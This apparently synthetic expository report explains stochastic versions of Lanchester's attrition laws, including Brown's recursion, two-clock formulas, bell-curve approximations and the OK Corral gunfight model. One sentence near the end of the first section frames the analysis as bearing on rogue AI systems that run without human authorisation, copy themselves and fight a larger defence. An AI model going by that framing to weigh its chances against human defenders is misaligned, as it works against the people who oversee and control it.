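# Stochastic Lanchester models and the survival chances of small forces

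## What do Lanchester's laws say about small forces?

Lanchester's laws are two formulas for predicting which side wins a battle of attrition and how many of its units survive. In such a battle, each side loses its soldiers, ships or aircraft one after another until one side has none left. The formulas use the number of units on each side and how good each unit is at destroying the enemy. The US Army still used modified versions in many of its combat simulations as of 2017, and biologists have tried the laws on fights between ant colonies.

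Lanchester's laws are deterministic, so the same starting numbers always produce the same winner with the same number of fighters left. That simplification may be tolerable for two large armies, but it is a bad one for a handful of fighters, because a couple of lucky shots can change which side outnumbers the other. Mathematicians have therefore built stochastic versions of the laws, in which chance determines each loss and an outnumbered force has some prospect of winning.

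Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, wanted to show why military aircraft should fight in large bodies. He published his argument in the journal *Engineering* in October 1914 and reprinted it in a book, Lanchester (1916), *Aircraft in Warfare*. M. Osipov, a Russian, published the same equations in a military journal in 1915. His work reached English readers as Osipov (1995), *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*. The translators, Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, believe that Osipov worked independently. They also note that two Americans had similar ideas earlier, Bradley Fiske in a 1905 essay and Jehu Valentine Chase in a 1902 naval staff paper that stayed secret until 1972.

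### The square law

Picture a firefight in the open, where everyone can aim at everyone. Let x be the number of fighters on the larger side and y the number on the smaller. Let a be the number of enemies that one fighter on the larger side puts out of action per minute, and b the same figure for the smaller side. Each side then loses people at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

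dx/dt = −b y

dy/dt = −a x

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and the minus sign marks a loss. The size of the targeted force does not affect its rate of loss, so a thousand people under aimed fire from fifty rifles lose no more per minute than a hundred would.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the quickest route from here to the result. Divide the first equation by the second and time drops out, which leaves dx/dy = b y / (a x), or a x dx = b y dy. Integrate both sides and multiply by two:

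a x² − b y² = constant

So if a side's fighting strength is its quality times the square of its number, the gap between the two strengths stays the same from the first shot to the last. That settles who wins. Suppose the larger side starts with the greater strength. The gap is positive and has to stay positive, so x cannot reach zero, and only the smaller side can run out of fighters. When it does, y is zero, and the constant gives the number of survivors. Writing x₀ and y₀ for the starting numbers:

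survivors = √(x₀² − (b/a) y₀²)

Osipov gives the example of 1,000 riflemen fighting 800 of equal quality. The larger force wins with 600 men left, so it loses 400 men and destroys all 800 of the enemy.

Under Lanchester's square law, a side with half the enemy's numbers needs four times the quality to draw level. In an example of MacKay's, three times the quality is not enough. Lanchester's own example was a machine gunner who does as much damage as sixteen riflemen. By the square law, replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 of these gunners, rather than the 63 or so given by simple division. With 250 gunners, the enemy aims at each one the fire it would have spread over four riflemen, so each gunner lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman would and does the work of four riflemen instead of sixteen.

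### The linear law

Lanchester contrasted this with ancient battle, where sword met shield and one man ordinarily faced one man. A general could bring up twice as many soldiers, but most of them would stand behind the line waiting for a turn. If d duels are under way at a given moment, the losses are

dx/dt = −b d

dy/dt = −a d

with a and b now standing for how fast a fighter on each side wins duels. Divide again, and dx/dy = b/a, so the quantity that stays constant is

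a x − b y

Under the linear law, a force's strength is its quality times the number of fighters, and the winner keeps x₀ − (b/a) y₀ fighters. Lanchester admitted in a footnote that this is not strictly true at the end of the battle, when the last few men each face more than one opponent.

Unaimed artillery fire also leads to the same law. Gunners who shell a wood without seeing anyone in it hit more people when the wood is fuller. Each side's losses are therefore proportional to the number of shooters times the number of targets: dx/dt = −b x y and dy/dt = −a x y. Dividing one equation by the other cancels x y, so a x − b y is again constant. The larger force fires more shells, but it is also easier to hit, and the two effects offset each other.

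### Three hundred against two hundred

In a hypothetical battle between 300 fighters and 200 of the same quality, the larger side would have √(90,000 − 40,000), or about 224, survivors under the square law, losing about 76. Under the linear law it would have 300 − 200 = 100 survivors, losing 200.

Small forces often choose a third kind of fight, guerrilla warfare. In the model that S. J. Deitchman published in 1962, a hidden guerrilla force aims at regular troops in the open, while the regulars can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, give the constant for this case as a x² − 2 b y, where x is the number of regulars. The last row of the table applies it to 200 guerrillas, assuming that a regular and a guerrilla hit equally often when the fight begins. All the figures were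 calculated for this report from the formulas and do not describe a real battle.

| Kind of fight | Survivors among the 300 | Quality the 200 need for a draw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aims at everyone (square law) | 224 | 2.25 times the enemy's |
| Duels, or fire into an area (linear law) | 100 | 1.5 times |
| The 200 hide and the 300 stand exposed (mixed) | 100 | 1.125 times |

At equal quality the 200 lose in every row, and they lose every time.

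A small force can improve its chances by choosing the conditions under which it fights. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners facing 1,200 riflemen, with each gunner again worth sixteen riflemen. At long range, with both sides firing into an area, the linear law applies and the gunners win, because 16 × 100 is more than 1,200. The riflemen's best move is to charge. Even if half of them fall on the way, the 600 who arrive fight under the square law and win, with a strength of 600² = 360,000 against 16 × 100² = 160,000. A small force therefore benefits from distance, cover or a narrow pass, while a large one benefits from getting close and bringing every weapon to bear.

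A smaller force can also win by splitting the enemy. In MacKay's example, a side with half the enemy's numbers and three times its quality loses a single pitched battle. If it can fight two equal halves of the enemy one after the other, it wins with nearly 60% of its people alive.

Cover and good tactics change the strengths that go into the formula, or which formula applies, but the result is still certain and doesn't depend on luck.

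### Where the laws break down

Lanchester took the square law to show the "complete impotence of small forces" that meet an overwhelming one in the open. If ten fighters face 1,000 of equal quality and fight to the last, the formula leaves the larger side with √(1,000,000 − 100), or 999.95, so the ten together destroy one-twentieth of one enemy.

A force can only lose whole soldiers. In a real fight the ten hit nobody, or one, or perhaps three, so 0.05 is at best a rough guide to the average over many such fights. Lanchester's equations treat an army's size as a quantity that shrinks continuously, and he conceded that a law built on averages "does not hold rigidly when the numbers become small". This hardly mattered for most of the battles he cared about, but it matters a great deal for a small force, whose numbers are small from the beginning.

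The laws are even less realistic for evenly matched forces, because real battles between equals leave somebody standing. If two sides have the same number and quality of fighters, the laws predict that each side will halve at regular intervals forever. After seven halvings, two forces of 100 are down to about 0.8 of a fighter each and still shooting. Lanchester described such a battle as "prolonged indefinitely", and in Slavík and Švígler's treatment too, both armies dwindle towards zero and neither wins.

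*On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) explains that when two sides are closely matched, random fluctuations eventually give one a decisive lead. Lanchester had noticed the same instability, remarking that any advantage tends to grow. Under the square law, if 100 fight 100 and one side lands the first hit, the predicted outcome changes from mutual annihilation to a win for that side with √(10,000 − 9,801), or about 14, survivors. A single hit matters much more when fewer people are fighting. If ten fight ten, the side that lands the first hit is predicted to win with more than four of its ten surviving.

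Historical battles weakly suggest that Lanchester's laws leave something out. Osipov listed 38 large battles of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the side with fewer troops won ten of them. Luck may have contributed to some of those ten wins, but Osipov also named morale, tactics, better weapons, heavier artillery and terrain as influences on a single battle. Any of these could let the smaller army win without luck, so a count of victories cannot distinguish luck from these other causes.

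### Putting chance in

A random process is a series of steps in which chance determines each step, such as a run of coin tosses or the weather from one day to the next. A Markov chain is a random process in which the odds for the next step depend only on the current state. In snakes and ladders, for example, a counter on square 40 has the same prospects whether it climbed a ladder or slid down a snake to get there.

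The state of a battle is the number of units left on each side. Hankin (2024), in *Discrete Lanchester attrition models*, suggests thinking of two fleets of battleships, each trying to sink the other. If five ships face three, the next sinking leaves either four against three or five against two. The odds between those outcomes depend on the current numbers and on how good the ships are, not on how the battle has gone so far. Kingman (2002), in *Stochastic aspects of Lanchester's theory of warfare*, set up Lanchester's battle in this way.

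The model assumes that the history of a battle affects what happens next only through the number of ships left. This leaves out a good deal, such as crews panicking after losing two ships in a row or gunners improving with practice. But the assumption lets the model count whole ships instead of fractions, and it means that every battle ends with a winner.

A side's win probability is the chance that it is the last with any units left. This is the share of battles it would win in the long run if the same two fleets fought repeatedly from the same start. An upset is a win by the side that would lose under the deterministic law.

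Kearney and Martin illustrate a stochastic Lanchester model with six fighters against five who are each twice as good. Under the square law, the five always win, with 2.6 survivors, because 2 × 5² = 50 is greater than 6² = 36. In the stochastic version, which differs only in that fighters fall one at a time and by chance, the six win about 31% of the time.

Some luck affects each unit separately, which ecologists call demographic stochasticity. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer* compares it to coin flips. It nearly cancels out in a large group but can badly skew the outcome for a small one. Other luck affects every unit on a side at once, as a sudden fog does to a fleet or a harsh season does in *A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks*. Ecologists call this environmental stochasticity, and adding more units does not average it away.

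Two questions remain. How often does a small force do better than the deterministic prediction, given its numbers, its quality and the kind of randomness involved? What does the answer imply for a few rogue AI systems that run without human authorisation, can set up more systems like themselves, and face a much larger defence?

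## How is the chance of winning a random battle calculated?

A fight to the finish between three ships and two of equal quality ends after two to four sinkings. That is few enough to list every way the fight can go and add up the chances of those each side wins. A battle of twenty against twenty can go about 138 billion ways, so instead of listing them, mathematicians calculate the odds for the smallest battles first and use those to calculate the odds for larger ones.

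### One loss at a time

The state of the battle is (x, y), where x and y are the numbers of units left on the two sides. The next loss changes the state to either (x − 1, y) or (x, y − 1), and the model must include a rule for how likely each is.

Lanchester's loss rates supply the rule. Under the square law, the y side loses units at the rate a x and the x side loses them at the rate b y. Klemm (1980), in *A Further Comparison of Deterministic and Stochastic Lanchester-Type Combat Models*, turns these rates into chances. In a very short time h, the y side loses one unit with probability a x h, the x side loses one with probability b y h, and two losses together are too unlikely to matter. Whenever the next loss comes, the chance that it falls on the y side is therefore

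A = a x / (a x + b y)

If five ships face three of equal quality, the next ship to sink is one of the three with probability 5/8.

Under the linear law, both loss rates are proportional to the number of duels under way, so the number cancels, leaving A = a / (a + b). When the fighters are of equal quality, A is 1/2, regardless of how many are waiting behind the line.

Klemm lists the conditions that the square-law rule assumes: every unit can reach every enemy, knows which targets are still alive and never fires at a dead one, and the survivors spread their fire evenly. In *Approximation Techniques and Optimal Decision Making for Stochastic Lanchester Models*, Perla objects that most modellers arrived at such rules by starting from Lanchester's equations and adding chance afterwards. Perla considers it sounder to state what each fighter does and derive the equations from that, and credits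 Alan Karr with the first rigorous derivations, in 1974.

With A in hand, the win probability follows from a short equation that Brown (1963), in *Theory of Combat*, set out. Let P(x, y) be the chance that the x side wins from the state (x, y). Then

P(x, y) = A P(x, y − 1) + (1 − A) P(x − 1, y)

The enemy suffers the next loss with probability A, leaving the x side to face y − 1 opponents. Otherwise, the x side loses a unit and continues with x − 1. The boundary conditions are P(x, 0) = 1, because the x side has won once no enemies are left, and P(0, y) = 0, because it has lost once it has no units left. Both conditions assume that forces fight to the last unit, which few real forces do.

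An equation like this, which defines each answer in terms of smaller cases, is called a recursion. A battle of twenty against twenty takes 400 small sums, one for each pair of force sizes, and a spreadsheet can do them instantly.

### Why the clock does not matter

Brown's recursion does not include time. The probability of winning is the same whether losses come every few seconds or once a week, because only their order determines which side runs out of troops first.

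Suppose fog halves the rate at which each side hits the other. Both a and b fall by half and A doesn't change, so the battle takes twice as long but each side's chance of winning stays the same. Kearney and Martin make the general point that dividing both loss rates by the same quantity, even one that changes as the forces shrink, alters how long victory takes but not the sequence of states leading to it.

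Menq and Chang (1993) apply this in a model where each side has infantry, engineer and weapons companies. They calculate the chance of winning from the sequence of losses alone, and the length of the battle separately.

Fog that blinds only one side affects the chance of winning, because it changes the ratio of the two rates and therefore A. The length of the battle also matters if reinforcements are due at a set time or one side can replace its losses, because a slower battle gives new troops more time to arrive.

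### Three against two by hand

Start with equal quality and the square law. One against one is an even fight, so P(1, 1) = 1/2. In two against one, the lone ship sinks first with probability 2/3 and the battle is over. Otherwise one ship faces one. So

P(2, 1) = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6

Three against two leads to either three against one or two against two. Two against two is even again. Three against one gives 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5/6 = 23/24. Putting these together,

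P(3, 2) = 3/5 × 23/24 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 31/40 = 0.775

The pair therefore win 22.5% of battles. Under Lanchester's square law, they always lose, and the three finish with √5, or about 2.24, survivors. In the random version, the most common outcome is that the three win without losing anyone (45% of battles). They win with two survivors in about 23% of battles and with one in about 9%, by this report's own calculation.

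Under the linear law, each side is equally likely to suffer the next loss, so the same calculation uses a probability of 1/2 at every step. The larger side's chance of winning is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 at two against one, 7/8 at three against one, and 1/2 × 7/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 11/16, or about 0.69, at three against two.

The smaller side does better under the linear law because early losses don't make the next exchange any harder. Suppose two soldiers are fighting three and one of the two is lost. Under the square law, the survivor faces three guns and has a 3/4 probability of being the next loss. In a series of duels, which the linear law describes, that probability is still 1/2.

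The table gives the smaller side's chance of winning in a few battles between fighters of equal quality. The square-law figures agree with Hankin's table, which covers up to nine ships a side. The linear-law figures were calculated for this report.

| Smaller side against larger | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| 2 against 3 | 31.3% | 22.5% |
| 3 against 5 | 22.7% | 11.3% |
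| 4 against 5 | 36.3% | 28.5% |
| 8 against 9 | 40.2% | 33.8% |

### The linear law as a race of coin tosses

The linear law allows a shortcut that avoids the recursion, because A never changes and each loss is therefore like a toss of the same coin. Heads, which has probability p = a / (a + b), removes one unit from the y side, and tails removes one from the x side. The x side wins if y heads turn up before x tails.

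The race doesn't always take the same number of tosses, which makes the outcomes awkward to count. The count is easier if the tossing continues after one side has won, up to a total of x + y − 1 tosses. The extra tosses can't change the winner, because the total must include either at least y heads or at least x tails, but can't include both, which would take x + y tosses. So the x side's chance of winning is the probability of at least y heads in x + y − 1 tosses, which is listed in tables of the binomial distribution.

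For three against two, that means at least two heads in four tosses of a fair coin. Of the sixteen equally likely sequences, one has no heads and four have exactly one. The other eleven have at least two, so the chance of winning is 11/16, as before.

### The square law and its two clocks

This shortcut doesn't work under the square law, because each loss changes the probability of which side will suffer the next one. Brown still found an exact formula, and D. G. Smith published one in 1965. Kearney and Martin derive it more simply, using the fact that the time between losses doesn't affect who wins.

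The battle begins with m units against n. When x and y units remain, the x side loses units at the rate b y and the y side at the rate a x. The calculation is difficult because each side's loss rate depends on the enemy's number. Since only the ratio of the rates matters, both can be divided by their product, (a x)(b y). The x side then loses units at the rate 1/(a x) and the y side at the rate 1/(b y). The odds on which side suffers each successive loss are unchanged, but each side's loss rate now depends only on its own number.

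In this version of the model, the two armies no longer fight each other. Each loses soldiers independently, and the larger an army is, the longer it waits on average for its next loss. These longer waits represent the protection that a large army gets from its own firepower.

When the x side has k units left, the wait for its next loss averages a k in the new units of time. The wait follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it lasts longer than t is e^(−t/(a k)). Exponential waits have no memory, which means the remaining time has the same distribution however long the wait has already lasted. The two sides' clocks can therefore run independently. When the y side loses a unit, the x side's wait continues, and the time left is distributed like a new wait, as the Markov chain requires.

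The winner is then the side with the longer lifetime. The x side lasts for the sum of m independent waits, with averages of a m, a (m − 1) and so on down to a. The y side lasts for the sum of n waits, with averages from b n down to b. *On Death Processes and Urn Models* (Kuba and Panholzer, 2011) uses the same two sums and shows that the method works for any rule in which a side's firepower depends only on its own number.

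To get the formula, begin with the chance that the x side is still alive at time t. A standard result for sums of exponential waits gives it as

w₁ e^(−t/a) + w₂ e^(−t/(2a)) + … + wₘ e^(−t/(m a))

The weight wⱼ is the product of j/(j − i) over every i from 1 to m except j. Some weights are negative, and they all add up to one.

Now put the y side's random lifetime in place of t and take the average. The y side's waits are independent, so the average splits into a product with one factor for each wait. The factor for the wait with k units left is a j/(a j + b k). The result is

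P(m, n) = Σⱼ wⱼ Πₖ [a j / (a j + b k)]

where Σ adds the terms for j from 1 to m and Π multiplies the factors for k from 1 to n. For two against one of equal quality, w₁ is −1 and w₂ is 2, so the formula gives −1 × 1/2 + 2 × 2/3 = 5/6, which matches the sum done by hand.

The lifetimes also show where the square law comes from. The x side's average lifetime is a (m + (m − 1) + … + 1), or a m(m + 1)/2. For large m this is close to a m²/2, half of the side's strength in Lanchester's formula. So the square law predicts, approximately, that the side with the longer average lifetime will win. An upset happens when the side with the shorter average lifetime outlasts the other.

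### Six against five

In Kearney and Martin's example, six fighters beat five opponents of twice their quality about 31% of the time, and such an upset can begin with the first loss.

By this report's calculation, the five have a 6/16, or 37.5%, chance of suffering the first loss. The six then face four opponents, and Lanchester's strengths shift from 36 against 50 to 36 against 32. That makes the six favourites, with about a 55% chance of winning. If the six suffer the first loss, the sides are level in numbers but their opponents are twice as good, and their chance drops to about 17%. Weighting the two cases gives 0.375 × 0.55 + 0.625 × 0.17, or about 31%. In the deterministic version, the first exchange has only one possible outcome, so the six never become favourites.

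The six do worse under the linear law. In a series of duels they would win only about 21% of the time, by this report's calculation, because numbers count for less and their strength is 6 against 10.

The exact formula is awkward to use even at this size. Its six terms, which include −3.01 and +2.34, nearly cancel, leaving 0.31. With larger forces the terms become enormous but still nearly cancel, so rounding each one can make the computed result badly wrong. Brown's recursion avoids this problem because it only averages numbers between zero and one. For armies too large for the recursion, Brown and later authors use an approximation based on the bell curve.

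### Who worked it out

More than once, people working on this subject have solved the same problem without knowing of one another. Soon after the Second World War, Philip Morse and George Kimball, who had done operations research for the US Navy, worked through a battle of five against three under both laws. According to *The Lanchester Theory of Combat and Some Related Subjects* (Wrigge, Fransen and Wigg, 1995), R. N. Snow was an early researcher in the mathematical theory of combat at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

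Brown's 1955 solution is, according to Klemm, apparently one of the oldest. It gives the chance of every state at every moment of the battle by summing over all the orders in which the losses could have occurred, each written as a string of zeros and ones. In a 1963 article, Brown left out time and concentrated on which side wins. Even so, Brown called the exact answer cumbersome, and Perla thought such expressions were too complex to have much practical value for extended analysis.

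In 1998 David Williams and Paul McIlroy reintroduced the equal-quality square-law battle as a model of the 1881 gunfight at the OK Corral in Arizona. Probability theorists began working on it, apparently unaware that Brown and Smith had already solved it, and Kearney and Martin now ask for the two to share the credit. Also in 1998, Wolfgang Stadje found the probabilities for much more general rules of combat, but Kuba and Panholzer remark that later authors seem not to have known of his paper.

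The rediscovery produced the easier method. Kingman studied a general version of the battle by running it backwards in time and adapting a known method for problems about drawing balls from an urn, but did not find a general formula for the outcome. In 2003, Kingman and Stanislav Volkov separated the two sides by giving each its own clock, an idea that Krishna Athreya and Samuel Karlin had introduced for urns in 1968. Kearney and Martin, like Kuba and Panholzer, apply the two clocks directly to the battle, without the urn or the time reversal.

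### The lone fighter

The calculation is simple for a single fighter, the smallest possible force. The fighter has to win every exchange, because losing one ends the battle.

When one fighter faces n opponents of equal quality under the square law, the first loss falls on the opponents with probability 1/(n + 1), the next with probability 1/n, and so on down to 1/2. Multiplying these gives the fighter a 1/(n + 1)! chance of winning, where (n + 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n + 1. The chance is 1 in 6 against two opponents, 1 in 24 against three, 1 in 720 against five, and about 1 in 40 million against ten. If the fighter instead fought the ten opponents one at a time, beating them all would be as likely as winning ten fair coin tosses in a row, which happens about once in a thousand times.

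Adding a second or third fighter greatly improves a lone fighter's chance of winning, though the odds against a much larger force remain poor. Hankin derives formulas for forces of two and three under the square law. Against ten opponents, a force of two wins about once in 117,000 battles and a force of three about once in 4,200. The second fighter multiplies the chance of winning by about 340, and the third multiplies it again by about 28.

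A lone fighter can also improve the odds by being better than each opponent. If the fighter is *a* times as good as each opponent, the chance of surviving the exchange with k opponents left is *a*/(*a* + k), and the probability of winning is the product of *a*/(*a* + k) for k from 1 to n. This is the general formula with m = 1.

By Lanchester's square law, one fighter is evenly matched with n opponents when a equals n squared, so a fighter facing ten needs to be a hundred times as good as each of them. In the random battle, by this report's calculation, a fighter that good beats ten opponents about 59% of the time, and the figure approaches 61% as n grows with a still equal to n squared.

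The reason is that people come in whole units. In Lanchester's equations, a lone fighter can be "half gone" and shoot half as fast, but a real one shoots at full rate until killed, so he or she kills the opponents sooner and spends less time under fire.

We can estimate the size of the effect by measuring time so that each opponent would land one fatal hit per unit of time on average. The fighter removes opponents at a rate of n squared, so clearing all n of them takes about 1/n of a unit. The number still shooting falls from n to zero in that time, averaging n/2. The fighter can therefore expect n/2 × 1/n, or half a fatal hit, compared with exactly one in Lanchester's even fight. If hits come at random and average one half, the chance of taking none is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61.

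Setting the product equal to one half shows that the fighter needs to be about 76 times as good, rather than a hundred, for an even chance against ten opponents. For large n, the requirement is about 0.72 n². These figures are also this report's calculations.

Counting casualties in whole units doesn't always favour the lone side. Under the deterministic linear law, a fighter n times as good as each opponent is evenly matched with n of them taken one at a time. In the random version, the fighter has to win n duels in a row, each with probability n/(n + 1). The chance of doing so is about 39% against ten opponents and approaches 37% as n grows. Only one duel is under way at a time in both versions, so the random version doesn't restore any firepower to the lone fighter. The fighter receives an average of one fatal hit over the series, and for large n the chance of receiving none is close to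 e^(−1), or about 37%.

The same effect shows up in the damage a doomed force does. Under Lanchester's square law, one fighter facing ten of equal quality destroys about 0.05 of an enemy fighter. In the random battle, the average is 0.10. For ten fighters against 1,000, Lanchester's figure is again 0.05, and the random average is about 0.055. The two figures are much closer here because each death among the ten removes only a tenth of their firepower.

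## How quickly do upsets become rare as forces grow?

Two fighters beat three of equal quality in 22.5% of square-law battles. When 200 face 300, the smaller side wins about once in 300 trillion battles. Good and bad luck nearly cancel out over so many losses, and a bell-curve approximation shows how fast this happens as forces grow.

### A bell curve from two clocks

In the two-clock version of the square-law battle, the side that lasts longer wins. The x side, starting with m fighters, lasts about a m²/2 on average, and the y side, starting with n, lasts about b n²/2.

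Each lifetime is a sum of exponential waits. The standard deviation of each wait equals its average, which is a k when the x side has k fighters left, so the variance of that wait is a²k². The waits are independent, so their variances add up to a²(1² + 2² + … + m²), or roughly a² m³/3, for the x side's lifetime and roughly b² n³/3 for the y side's.

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent waits approximately follows a bell curve, provided no single wait dominates the sum. The same goes for the difference between the two lifetimes. Its average is the difference between the two averages, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives

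z = ½(a m² − b n²) / √[(a² m³ + b² n³)/3]

and the x side's win probability is approximately Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is 1/2, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) about 0.98. Brown published approximations of this kind in 1963, and Kearney and Martin derive this one from the two clocks.

The numerator of the formula is half the difference between Lanchester's two strengths. The favourite is therefore the side that must win under Lanchester's law, and the denominator determines how likely it is to win.

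Kearney and Martin check the formula on twelve fighters against ten of equal quality. The average lifetimes are 72 and 50, a difference of 22. The variances, 576 and 333, add up to 909, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 30. That makes z 22/30, or 0.73, so the twelve should win about 77% of the time, compared with the exact figure of 76.8%.

### Three to two at every scale

If both forces grow by a factor of c, the formula's numerator grows by c² and its denominator by c^1.5, so z grows by √c. For example, z is 0.73 at 3 against 2, 2.3 at 30 against 20, and 7.3 at 300 against 200. The area under a bell curve beyond z shrinks extremely fast over that range.

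The table gives the smaller side's chance of winning when the two sides are equal in quality. The exact square-law figures in the first three rows come from Hankin. The other figures were calculated for this report.

| Forces | Square law, exact | Square law, bell curve | Linear law, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | 22.5% | 23.2% | 31.3% |
| 6 against 4 | 13.9% | 15.0% | 25.4% |
| 9 against 6 | 9.1% | 10.2% | 21.2% |
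| 30 against 20 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| 300 against 200 | 1 in 300 trillion | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 280,000 |

Under the square law, when large forces fight at odds of three to two, adding three fighters to the larger side and two to the smaller cuts the chance of an upset by about a quarter, by this report's calculation. Upsets also become rare under the linear law, but much more slowly. At 300 against 200, they are about a billion times as likely as under the square law.

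### How big a lead is safe?

Holding the ratio at three to two means that the gap between the sides keeps growing. Hankin asks a more useful question for a commander: how many extra ships does it take to win with a given probability? When the sides are of equal quality and nearly equal in number, the formula for large forces simplifies to

win probability ≈ Φ(√3 (m − n)/√(m + n))

In *Martingales in the OK Corral*, Kingman (1999) proved that the win probability converges to this value as the forces grow. The outcome is uncertain only when the gap in numbers is comparable to the square root of the total. Kingman points out that a side with a lead of more than 2√(m + n) wins more than 99.97% of the time. With 20,000 fighters in total, that is a lead of 283.

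For the linear law, the race of coin tosses gives a similar formula without the √3:

win probability ≈ Φ((m − n)/√(m + n))

So a side needs a lead about 1.7 times as large to be equally safe. This table, calculated for this report, gives the number of extra fighters a side needs to keep its chance of losing to about 10%.

| Enemy's number | Extra fighters, square law | Extra fighters, linear law |
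|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 100 | 11 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 105 | 182 |

Under the square law, a side needs 40% more fighters to win about nine battles in ten against ten opponents, but only about 1% more against 10,000. A force of 100 facing 111 still wins about one battle in ten, while a force of 10,000 facing 11,100 has practically no chance.

The factor of √3 arises because luck matters less as a square-law battle goes on. Under the linear law, every loss shifts the balance of strength by one fighter. Under the square law, strength depends on squared numbers, and a loss shifts the difference between the squares by roughly the total number of people still fighting. That total shrinks during the battle, so the last losses hardly matter. The resulting variance is a third of what it would be if every loss counted as much as the first. The standard deviation is therefore smaller by a factor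 of √3, and a smaller lead is enough to make upsets rare.

The stronger side can lose its whole advantage during a battle and still win. Kearney and Martin observe that the weaker side can't win without first drawing level in strength, and from there it wins about half the time. So the chance that the sides become evenly matched at some point is about twice the chance of an upset. A commander with a 10% risk of defeat has roughly a 20% risk of losing the whole advantage at some point.

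All this assumes a fight to the finish. If a side gives up easily, a little early luck decides the battle, however large the forces are. Hankin also works out battles in which a fleet surrenders as soon as it is two ships behind. For large fleets, a one-ship lead then wins about 75% of the time, because the leader either sinks the next ship and wins or loses one and returns to an even fight. If 1,000 ships fought 999 to the last, the larger fleet would win only about 51.5% of the time.

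### Where the bell curve misleads

The approximation treats each lifetime as the sum of many small waits, which describes a very small force poorly. With three fighters, the wait for the first loss accounts for 9/14 of the variance. The errors in the table are still only about one percentage point for 3 against 2 and 9 against 6, partly because the approximation makes similar errors in the lifetimes of forces of equal quality.

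The errors are larger when the fighters differ in quality. In an example from Kearney and Martin, twelve fighters face eight who are each twice as good. The twelve win 57.5% of the time, but the formula puts their chance at nearly 60%. It replaces the exact average lifetime, a m(m + 1)/2, with a m²/2, which shortens the lifetime of the twelve by six units of time and that of their opponents by eight. When a lone fighter faces ten opponents and is a hundred times as good as each of them, the formula gives the lone fighter an even chance, while the exact chance is about 59%. In both cases, the formula understates the chances of the smaller, better side because it ignores that fighters come in whole units.

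The bell curve is also inaccurate in the far tail. At 300 against 200, it overstates the smaller side's chance of winning nearly fortyfold. An upset on that scale mostly requires the larger force to have an unusually short lifetime. That lifetime is a sum of waits that can't be negative, so it is less likely to fall far below its average than a bell curve implies. Perla gives a similar warning about the linear law and recommends large-deviation theory, the mathematics of very unlikely outcomes, for studying extreme events.

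Such an error is harmless when both probabilities are practically zero. A more serious problem is that these tiny probabilities are valid only if chance affects each fighter separately. In *The Stochastic Properties of Large Battle Models*, Brooks (1965) showed that casualties in a large battle vary little between runs, relative to the size of the forces, if each weapon's fate strongly affects the fates of only a few others. Lanchester's two laws meet this condition, but if one accident can disable half an army, the condition fails and an estimate of 1 in 300 trillion would be far too low.

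### The OK Corral

Williams and McIlroy (1998), in *The OK Corral and the Power of the Law*, asked how many gunmen would survive on average if two evenly matched lines, every gunman "a hopeless shot", kept firing until one side was dead. This is the square-law battle with equal quality on both sides.

Under Lanchester's law, an even fight leaves no survivors. Williams and McIlroy calculated by recursion that 8,192 gunmen a side leave an average of 904.38 survivors, all on the winning side. The average is close to 1.05 m^(3/4), where m is the number on each side. This formula gives 904.69 for 8,192 a side. Williams and McIlroy first noticed the 3/4-power growth in simulations. It means that doubling both sides multiplies the average number of survivors by about 1.68 instead of 2.

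The power of 0.75 comes from the quantity that Lanchester thought was constant, which is x² − y² when the two sides are of equal quality. It starts at zero in an even fight, and each loss moves it up or down by roughly the total number of people still standing. These moves cancel on average, but their variances add up to about (2m)³/3, so x² − y² typically ends about (2m)^1.5/√3 away from zero. One side has nobody left by then, so this distance is the square of the number of survivors. Taking the square root turns the power of 1.5 into 0.75.

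With 8,192 on each side, the typical distance from zero is about 1.2 million, and its square root is about 1,100. The average number of survivors is somewhat lower, at 904, because the outcomes vary widely.

Williams and McIlroy offered this as a heuristic argument, and Kingman proved it a year later using martingales, which are quantities whose expected value stays the same throughout a random process. Kingman found that (x + ½)² − (y + ½)² is a martingale for this battle, so a slightly adjusted version of Lanchester's constant stays the same on average, although it varies within any single battle. Kingman also found the full distribution of the number of survivors. By this report's calculation from that result, nine out of ten battles with 8,192 people on each side leave between about 275 and 1,540 survivors. Kingman's 2002 paper extends the result to a more general class of battles, and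 *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) gives a short proof using two independent processes.

Kingman and Volkov (2003), in *Solution to the OK Corral Model via Decoupling of Friedman's Urn*, connected the gunfight to Friedman's urn, a model introduced in 1949. The urn contains black and white balls. In the version they use, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds a ball of the opposite colour. If most of the balls are black, the next ball added will probably be white, so the two colours tend to even out.

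A gunfight is this urn process run backwards. Each shot removes someone from the side opposite the shooter, and the gap between the two sides tends to widen. Kingman and Volkov found that the probability of any path a fight can take from a given start to a given end differs from that of the reversed path in the urn only by a factor that is the same for all those paths. The factor of 3 also appears in the urn. After many draws, the difference between the numbers of balls of each colour has a third of the variance it would have if a fair coin decided each new ball's colour.

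The connection let them estimate the chance of each number of survivors, as well as the average. When 20 fight 20, for example, exactly five people survive in about 5.4% of battles. They also published an exact formula for these chances, but Magnus Wiktorsson spotted a mistake in it, and in 2019 they published a simpler, correct version. The 5.4% figure was already correct, and the mistake did not affect the 3/4 power.

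### When the average battle leaves Lanchester's curve

If the same battle is run thousands of times under the square law, the average numbers left at each moment match Lanchester's equations exactly until some runs start to end. While both sides have someone left in every run, each side's average losses per minute are proportional to the enemy's average number, as in the equations.

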